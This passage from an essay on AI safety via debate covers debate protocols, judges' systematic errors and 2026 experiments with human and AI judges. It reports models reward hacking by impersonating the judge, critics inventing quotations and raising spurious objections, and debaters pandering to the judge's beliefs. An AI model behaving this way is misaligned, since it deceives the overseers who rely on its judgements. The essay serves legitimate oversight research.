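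In the meantime, an honest debater can argue that nobody can settle the question within the limits of the debate. Irving and colleagues propose that judges reward this admission if the debater can justify it. The supervisor would then get no answer instead of a wrong one.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A person can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p − 1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime. This proves that 91 has factors other than 1 and itself without identifying them as 7 and 13. Similar tests can quickly show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime, even when no published method could find its factors on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

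Suppose Alice falsely claims that such a number is prime. If it had factors other than 1 and itself, one of them would be no larger than its square root. So she picks a number X below the square root and makes two sub-claims: that there is no factor from 2 up to X, and none between X and the square root. Bob can prove that at least one sub-claim is false, but he has to guess which. If he could always tell, he could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range.

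In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that there is a flaw, but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano encountered such arguments when people debated physics problems under their rules. A dishonest debater could build one by repeatedly choosing plausible sub-claims that might or might not be true. The judge could not easily tell it from an honest argument, because an honest argument can also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can insist that it contains an error somewhere.

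In 1870, Hoüel was briefly in Bob's position. He knew that Carton's proof of the parallel postulate had to be wrong but had not yet found the faulty step. If he had never found it, a judge who decided the debate by checking one step of Carton's proof would probably have checked a sound one and sided with Carton.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob can win without finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward is proportional to the size of his error. In the last round, his estimate is compared with the judge's answer.

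Suppose Alice's claim depends on ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true and the whole claim no chance. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate for it is only ten percentage points too low, and she gains little by pointing this out. If she hides the flaw again among ten further sub-claims, his error shrinks to about one percentage point.

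A dishonest Bob can give the same estimates when all ten sub-claims are true. The protocol therefore guarantees that an honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the sub-claims' probabilities change the conclusion's probability only slightly. An honest Bob can beat a false argument on average whether or not it is stable. The rules thus reject some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. The main theorem was wrong at first because the definition of stability contained a mistake. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake, and are now among the paper's authors.

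### Why proofs are the hardest case

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's estimates with a simpler test. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with that. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides whether the last sub-claim is true. Bob needs to know how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, but not which of them is false.

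Sensitivity is the smallest total weight that can be divided among the sub-claims so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. If Alice's conclusion is false and Bob picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight in this smallest assignment, his chance of picking a false one is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

Suppose a conclusion is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the conclusion, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it. Each of the 66 therefore needs a weight of only 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. If Bob checks one of them at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding a false sub-claim, or slightly more than 1 in 4. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the conclusion, a single error would overturn the conclusion. Each of the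 50 then needs a weight of 1, and Bob's chance may be as low as 1 in 50.

If a proof needs all of its q steps, an error in any one of them overturns the conclusion, so each step must have a weight of at least 1 and the total must be at least q. This is the highest sensitivity an argument with q sub-claims can have, because giving every sub-claim a weight of 1 is always enough. If the proof contains one false step, a random pick has only a 1 in q chance of finding it.

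The effect multiplies over several rounds. With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, there are 970,299 leaf claims. If the sensitivity is 4 at each level, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and repeating the debate about 190 times gives him a 95% chance. If every sub-claim is necessary, his chance in one debate can be as low as 1 in 970,299, and he would need about 2.9 million debates to reach 95%. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it relies only on the judge's answers to questions, without any information about how the judge reaches them.

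Mathematical proofs, the usual example of arguments made of checkable steps, are the hardest for this method. Short proofs are manageable because Bob can read the whole proof and point to the mistake. For long ones, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring the debaters to supply Lean proofs of any mathematical sub-claims, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

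### A debate before a judge with Kronecker's views

Cantor's diagonal argument has only four lines, and any competent debater could find a flaw in it if there were one. Suppose the judge holds the views that Kronecker set out in his 1891 lectures. Alice and Bob debate whether the endless sequences of 0s and 1s form a larger infinity than the whole numbers. Alice says yes, which is the standard answer in mathematics, and Bob says no. Alice makes five sub-claims.

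| Alice's sub-claim | The judge's likely response |
|---|---|
| Changing the nth symbol of the nth sequence on a list, for every n, produces a sequence D. | Accepts it, because there is a rule for calculating D |
| D differs from every sequence on the list. | Accepts it |
| So no list contains every sequence. | Accepts it |
| All the endless sequences together form a finished collection, including those that follow no law. | Doubts it |
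| An infinite collection is larger than the whole numbers if no list contains all its members. | Accepts it as a definition |

Bob grants everything except the fourth sub-claim. Alice splits that into two claims, that an endless sequence can exist even if no law determines its symbols, and that all such sequences together form a collection. Bob challenges the first, which becomes the leaf claim. A judge who extends Kronecker's demand for a law from irrational numbers to sequences rejects it, and Alice loses.

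Alice has no smaller claims that would persuade the judge. She could cite Zermelo's axioms, but a judge who rejects sequences without a law will also reject the axiom that all the subsets of an infinite set form a set. She could argue that the axioms are consistent, but consistent premises can be false. Or she could describe how much useful mathematics depends on them, which may be a good reason to adopt them but does not oblige the judge to.

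Bob never has to misrepresent Cantor's proof. He could even adapt Hadamard's point about functions by pointing out that if every sequence needs a description, there are only countably many sequences. "No" is a defensible answer on the judge's understanding of "sequence", so Alice and the judge also disagree about what the question means.

In the formal models, the judge is the oracle, so the leaf claim in this debate is false by definition and "no" is the correct answer. In practice, training would reward the AI system for saying no, and after many such debates it would learn to give whatever answers its judges' premises support. Irving and colleagues foresaw that an argument might use "premises that both Alice and Bob agree on but the human does not". They suggest choosing better judges, training them, or taking a majority vote, but choosing judges for their reasoning ability would not have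 excluded Kronecker.

### Judges who are wrong in unknown places

It is debatable whether Kronecker was wrong, but judges also make plain mistakes. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues depends on what they call good human input, meaning that the judges reliably reward correct answers to the questions that reach them. The case treats debate as a shortcut to the result of an ideal process, in which the judges would examine every possible breakdown of a question and decide every leaf claim. If the judges share a mistaken belief, the ideal process will give wrong answers too. Irving writes in an online comment that systematic bias can break this ideal process before the debate rules matter.

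Random errors should cancel out over many training debates, but shared errors will not. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause such errors. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing judges on questions with known answers, such as mathematical ones, but admit that a judge who does well on those may do badly elsewhere. They expect this to be one of the most difficult parts of the safety case.

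*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes debate rules for judges who are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, when nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may mark up to that fraction of all possible questions, and if the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every choice Bob could make. She would lose if her whole case rested on one question that Bob could mark, but could win if she had more separate lines of support than he could block with his marks.

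The rule requires someone to decide what ε is a fraction of. Irving points out that it could be a fraction of the questions people normally meet, or of the questions trained debaters bring to the judge. The two sets could be very different, because debaters might steer towards strange questions that people seldom consider and usually get wrong. Questions about sequences that follow no law are a tiny fraction of those people normally meet, but the outcome of the debate about Cantor depends on them.

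In reply to the post, the AI alignment writer Wei Dai objected that nobody can measure ε for questions that have no independent source of correct answers. Dai also objected that even a tiny fraction of all questions may include everything relevant to the one under debate. Suppose the judge were replaced by a perfect oracle that could tell whether any computer program will ever stop. The questions that bear on one program are a negligible share of all such questions, so Bob could mark them all. Alice could then win only if she could prove her answer without the oracle.

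Irving answered that teams of experts with more time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would help to estimate ε. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. He admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". It measures how cautious developers can be while the system still makes progress, which is not necessarily related to how often the judges are wrong. He did not directly answer the objection about relevant questions, which seems to me the harder of the two.

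The proposal also protects against only one kind of error. It stops Alice from winning with a false claim that the judge mistakenly accepts. But if the judge mistakenly rejects a true premise, Alice still needs an argument that avoids it. She has none for a larger infinity, because every such argument has to assume a premise of that kind. Her defeat should then count as a failure to find a robust argument, not as proof that the answer is no.

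### From the leaf claims to the conclusion

Lewis Carroll's Tortoise granted every premise and still refused to accept the conclusion. A judge with belief bias might similarly agree with each of Alice's leaf claims but award the debate to Bob because her conclusion seems absurd.

One way to prevent this is to ask the judge only about the leaf claim, which is the last sub-claim the debate reaches. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the participants agree before the debate on a rule for working out whether a claim is true from its sub-claims. The rule might require all of them to be true, or most of them. Once the judge has decided the leaf claim, the rules determine the winner. A judge deciding whether 91 is prime does not need an opinion about how many primes there are up to 100, so a surprising total cannot affect the verdict. This addresses belief bias well, provided the judge cannot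 guess which conclusion the leaf claim supports.

But the participants still have to agree on the rule. Brouwer would not have accepted a rule that counts "there is such a number" as true whenever "there is no such number" leads to a contradiction. An objection to the rule therefore arises before the debate instead of after it. The people who act on the answer also have to trust a conclusion that the judge may never have seen.

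### Asking only what follows

Many of these difficulties disappear if the question states its premises. A supervisor could ask whether it follows from Zermelo's axioms, by the ordinary rules of logic, that the endless sequences form a larger infinity than the whole numbers, instead of asking whether they do. Bob could then no longer object that sequences without a law do not exist, because the question assumes that they do. The remaining leaf claims would only be about whether one statement follows from others, and a judge with Kronecker's views could decide those as well as anyone, so Alice would win.

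Saccheri could also have judged such a debate fairly, since he had proved theorems from the denial of the parallel postulate. If he claimed that the denial led to a contradiction, an opponent could narrow the dispute to the infinitely distant point in his argument and ask him to show from the premises that it lies on either line. Brouwer would also accept a question that lists the permitted rules of logic.

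The drawback is that the supervisor can no longer learn from the verdict whether the conclusion is true. "If Frege's laws hold, then 1 = 2" is a correct conditional statement, and an honest debater should win by defending it. Somebody still has to decide whether to believe the premises, and an AI system could mislead people with a valid argument from premises it chose badly. Conditional questions are most useful when people already agree on the premises, or when they want to find out which one they disagree about. Lean's list of the axioms behind a theorem is useful in the same way.

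Many of the questions people want AI systems to answer have no agreed axioms. Irving and colleagues give the example of whether to interview a job applicant. Buhl and colleagues want debate to check whether an AI system's research papers contain false claims. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that much of the research needed to make AI safe consists of tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A debate could establish that if a new AI system behaves in use as it did in testing, it is safe to release. The judge could check every step of that argument and still not know whether the system will behave the same way.

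## Experiments with judges who start from a false belief

The theorems about debate assume that the judge decides leaf claims correctly. Real judges start with some false beliefs, and only experiments can show whether a debate corrects them. In 2026 several teams tested this with people and AI models as judges.

### Ten topics and two starting beliefs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as laboratory nuclear fusion and images of black holes.

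Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as whether or not people have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. About half chose the false one. Participants then chose between two narrower statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the flight example, the true narrow statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the false one was that the government funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. People who held the false general belief tended to choose the false narrow statement too.

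Participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for one of the narrow statements in turns of up to 100 words. One copy pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist", which would be a good argument, but its premise is false. Afterwards the participants chose again. A separate group questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

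| | People | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (p = 0.028). After the debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 switched the other way. The adviser changed more minds, but 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. The adviser also raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68 after a debate.

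The improvement is modest, however. At the end, 53 of the 92 debate readers were right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. People with the false general belief made most of the gains, but they were still wrong more often than right, and their improvement is not statistically significant on its own.

In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one narrow question and then answered a different question about the same topic. For example, someone who learns from a debate that Concorde carried passengers should find it easier to believe that an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but with only 89 answers, the difference could easily be chance.

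### How much the participants had to give up

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people would have weak beliefs, because strong beliefs tend to concern subjects, such as politics, that lack an agreed correct answer to score against. Readers of the debates began with an average confidence of only 58. Someone who doubts that supersonic airliners ever flew is missing a fact that a debater can supply. Kronecker rejected the way Cantor reasoned about infinity, so his objection to Cantor's sets did not come from a missing fact. No question in the experiment depended on what counts as a proof or whether a certain kind of object exists.

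*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Salman Rahman and colleagues, used more contentious topics. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), judges with mainstream or sceptical beliefs evaluated claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Some judges were people, and others were AI models playing characters with similar beliefs. The AI judges with characters were more accurate than both the people and the AI judges without characters. People improved less than in the 2026 study, though they also started out more accurate. Beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change are probably firmer than beliefs about fusion reactors, but they are still beliefs about facts.

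Participants in the 2026 study also had less time than the mathematicians in the historical cases. They read at most about 600 words of debate, whereas a specialist can spend years looking for a flaw or a better reply. More time can help someone find the truth, as it did when Dedekind took up to two days to find the fault in Cantor's first proof about the line and the square. It can also help someone build a better case for a mistaken view, as Saccheri did when he added a second faulty refutation to his first. A short debate with someone new to the subject tests neither possibility.

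### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges, which made more than 75,000 decisions across all the experiments. Some judges simply answered the questions. Others were told to adopt a general belief, which was true for half of them and false for the rest.

| Judge | Belief in the instructions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 84.9% | 90.4% |
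| Claude Sonnet 4 | none | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | none | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | half true, half false | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | half true, half false | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | half true, half false | 52.3% | 50.8% |

All the changes in the table are significant except the two for Claude Sonnet 4. The overall change in the last row is small because debate moved two groups of Claude judges in opposite directions. Those with a true belief rose from 91.4% to 93.4%, while those with a false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, so each group moved slightly further towards the side that matched its instructions. A single adviser had the opposite effect, lowering the first group to 75% and raising the second to 21%.

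These judges probably did not hold false beliefs in the way a person does. They were told to answer from an assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a judge that kept its answer may only have been giving more weight to the first instruction. Without such instructions, most of the larger models already knew the answers and had little to learn from a debate. All of these judges are also much weaker than the best models now available. The results therefore show more about how unpredictable AI judges can be than about whether debate can correct a mistaken judge.

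### Rhetoric and the judge's point of view

A debater can also win by exploiting the way people read. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story.

In most of the debates, one side also used a rhetorical device: early framing to anchor the reader's judgement, a logical fallacy, professional-sounding jargon, or greater length. Liu and colleagues applied each device to the true side in some debates and the false side in others, leaving the opponent's text unchanged.

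On average, the devices shifted judgements by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would win half the time in a plain debate would win about 59% of the time if it alone used a device, and about 41% if only its opponent did. The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. The average therefore applies to devices that had already worked on an AI judge, though a debater in training would also keep whatever worked.

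People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This difference looks larger than the effect of the devices, but there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, and the two in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier to solve. In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, an AI judge favoured the second speaker instead.

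The 88 people who correctly identified which side had used a device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising a device may help people resist it. But they identified the side after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

Liu and colleagues did not measure what participants believed beforehand. The 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues tested whether debaters adapt to what they think the judge believes. Four AI models gave their own views on 145 moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. Each model then chose which side to defend before a judge whose described character conflicted with its view. The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

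A debater that behaved this way would tell a judge like Kronecker what he already believed. In the experiment, though, the models were more persuasive when they defended their own views than when they switched to the judge's, perhaps because the actual judge, another AI model, was told to be objective rather than to play the character. The questions had no agreed answers, so the study could not measure whether pandering made the judge less accurate.

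### When checking makes a wrong belief stronger

In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people had time to check an answer but no opponent to point out its flaws. The 106 participants answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a first opinion, saw an answer from the AI model GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right.

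After the research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing that specifically contradicted it. Finding no contradiction is weak evidence unless the search would probably have found one if the answer were wrong, and these were beginners researching specialist subjects. The research did help somewhat, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But they ended up right about 74% of the time, and they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every answer from the AI.

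An opposing debater could point out the contradiction that such a reader misses. In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed some participants a short AI-written argument for each possible answer. Those participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only talked to the AI model and 75% for the model alone. One round of argument did not make people more accurate than the model they were supposed to check.

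The judge also has to test what the opponent says. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger AI debaters with weaker AI judges on programming and visual logic puzzles. In three of five pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise its objections as if they were a witness's testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that a checkable step helps only if the judge checks it.

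### Training debaters to win

The experiments described so far used debaters that were not trained to win debates. Training gives a debater many chances to discover what its judge will accept. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first success with such training, using questions about written passages.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge decides what to reward. Reward hacking is earning those rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. In ordinary training, the judge saw only the solution. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions included text impersonating the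 judge or a critic. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

With debate, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers instead of a judge. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because nobody would know when to stop training without an answer key.

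This success depended on limiting the length of the critiques. Without a limit, the critic wrote long critiques and won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues capped them at 150 words. Even then, a critic instructed to be honest and confirm correct solutions learned to quibble about the wording of problems, because quibbling sometimes worked. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations.

According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 also produced more correct solutions, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues think this is the normal outcome unless the rules restrain the debaters. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could solve before training.

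In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an answer key to reward a critic for convincing a weaker judge of the correct verdict on a mathematical solution, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic made slow progress, and persuading the judge proved harder to learn than telling right solutions from wrong ones, which the critic learned to do accurately with different training. The team suggests that the judge's verdicts changed too rarely or too erratically for the critic to learn from them.

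### When a jury helps

Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among judges as one way to correct a single judge's mistakes. If judges make their mistakes independently, a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge when each is right more than half the time, but less likely when each is usually wrong.

| Jurors | Majority correct if each is right 60% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 40% of the time |
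|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

To test voting, Carro and colleagues sorted answers they had already collected into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. When they gave more confident people more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Most of this improvement came from the debate. In a largely overlapping sample, individuals who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time, so weighted voting added about four points. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, since people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. Confidence would be less useful with a single adviser, which made people more confident without making them more accurate.

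In a separate experiment, human judges discussed the debate in small groups for up to ten minutes. This did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

The groups' starting beliefs mattered a great deal. In 36 groups, most members had begun with the true general belief, and the weighted vote after the debate was right in 31 of them. In the other 36, most had begun with the false belief, and the vote was right in only 16. Debate had helped these groups too, since only 7 had been right before it.

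Suppose jurors share a false belief that affects three questions in ten. Each juror is right on 20% of those questions and 80% of the rest, or 62% overall. Adding jurors would make the jury more likely to be right on the unaffected questions but also more likely to be wrong on the affected ones, so even a very large jury would be right only about 70% of the time.

AI juries have this problem in an extreme form. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the errors of judges built from one Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one test, where 1 would mean they always erred together. By the usual formula for averaging correlated measurements, seven judges with a correlation of 0.95 give about as much information as 1.04 independent ones. Mixing models from different companies did not make the errors independent either. In *SLMJury* (2026), the most accurate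 of ten three-model juries beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes.

Discussion among judges can make their verdicts worse. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss each debate, with one more judge on one side than on the other. The table shows how often a judge in the minority switched to the majority's side.

| Panel | Minority judge with the correct answer | Minority judge with the wrong answer |
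|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, judges in a correct minority changed their answers more often than judges in a wrong one. This difference may be due to chance, because it is not significant after allowing for how confident each side was (p = 0.22). The evidence that judges follow the majority is stronger. In panels of three copies, minority judges changed their answers 25.1% of the time and majority judges 8.2%. Mixed panels did better, and discussion raised the accuracy of those with seven judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in mixed panels differed in both character and underlying model, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

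These results fit a warning by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the three argue that systematic errors by judges can let a dishonest debater win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. They also predict that a majority vote will preserve an error that most jurors share, however large the jury.

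Diversity helps most when jurors lack different facts or fall for different tricks, because a debater then needs an argument that fools most of them at once. It helps less when the disagreement is about premises. Twelve jurors who shared Kronecker's demand for a law could all follow the diagonal argument and still vote unanimously against a larger infinity. Replacing seven of them with people who thought like Hadamard would change the verdict, even though neither debater had said anything new.
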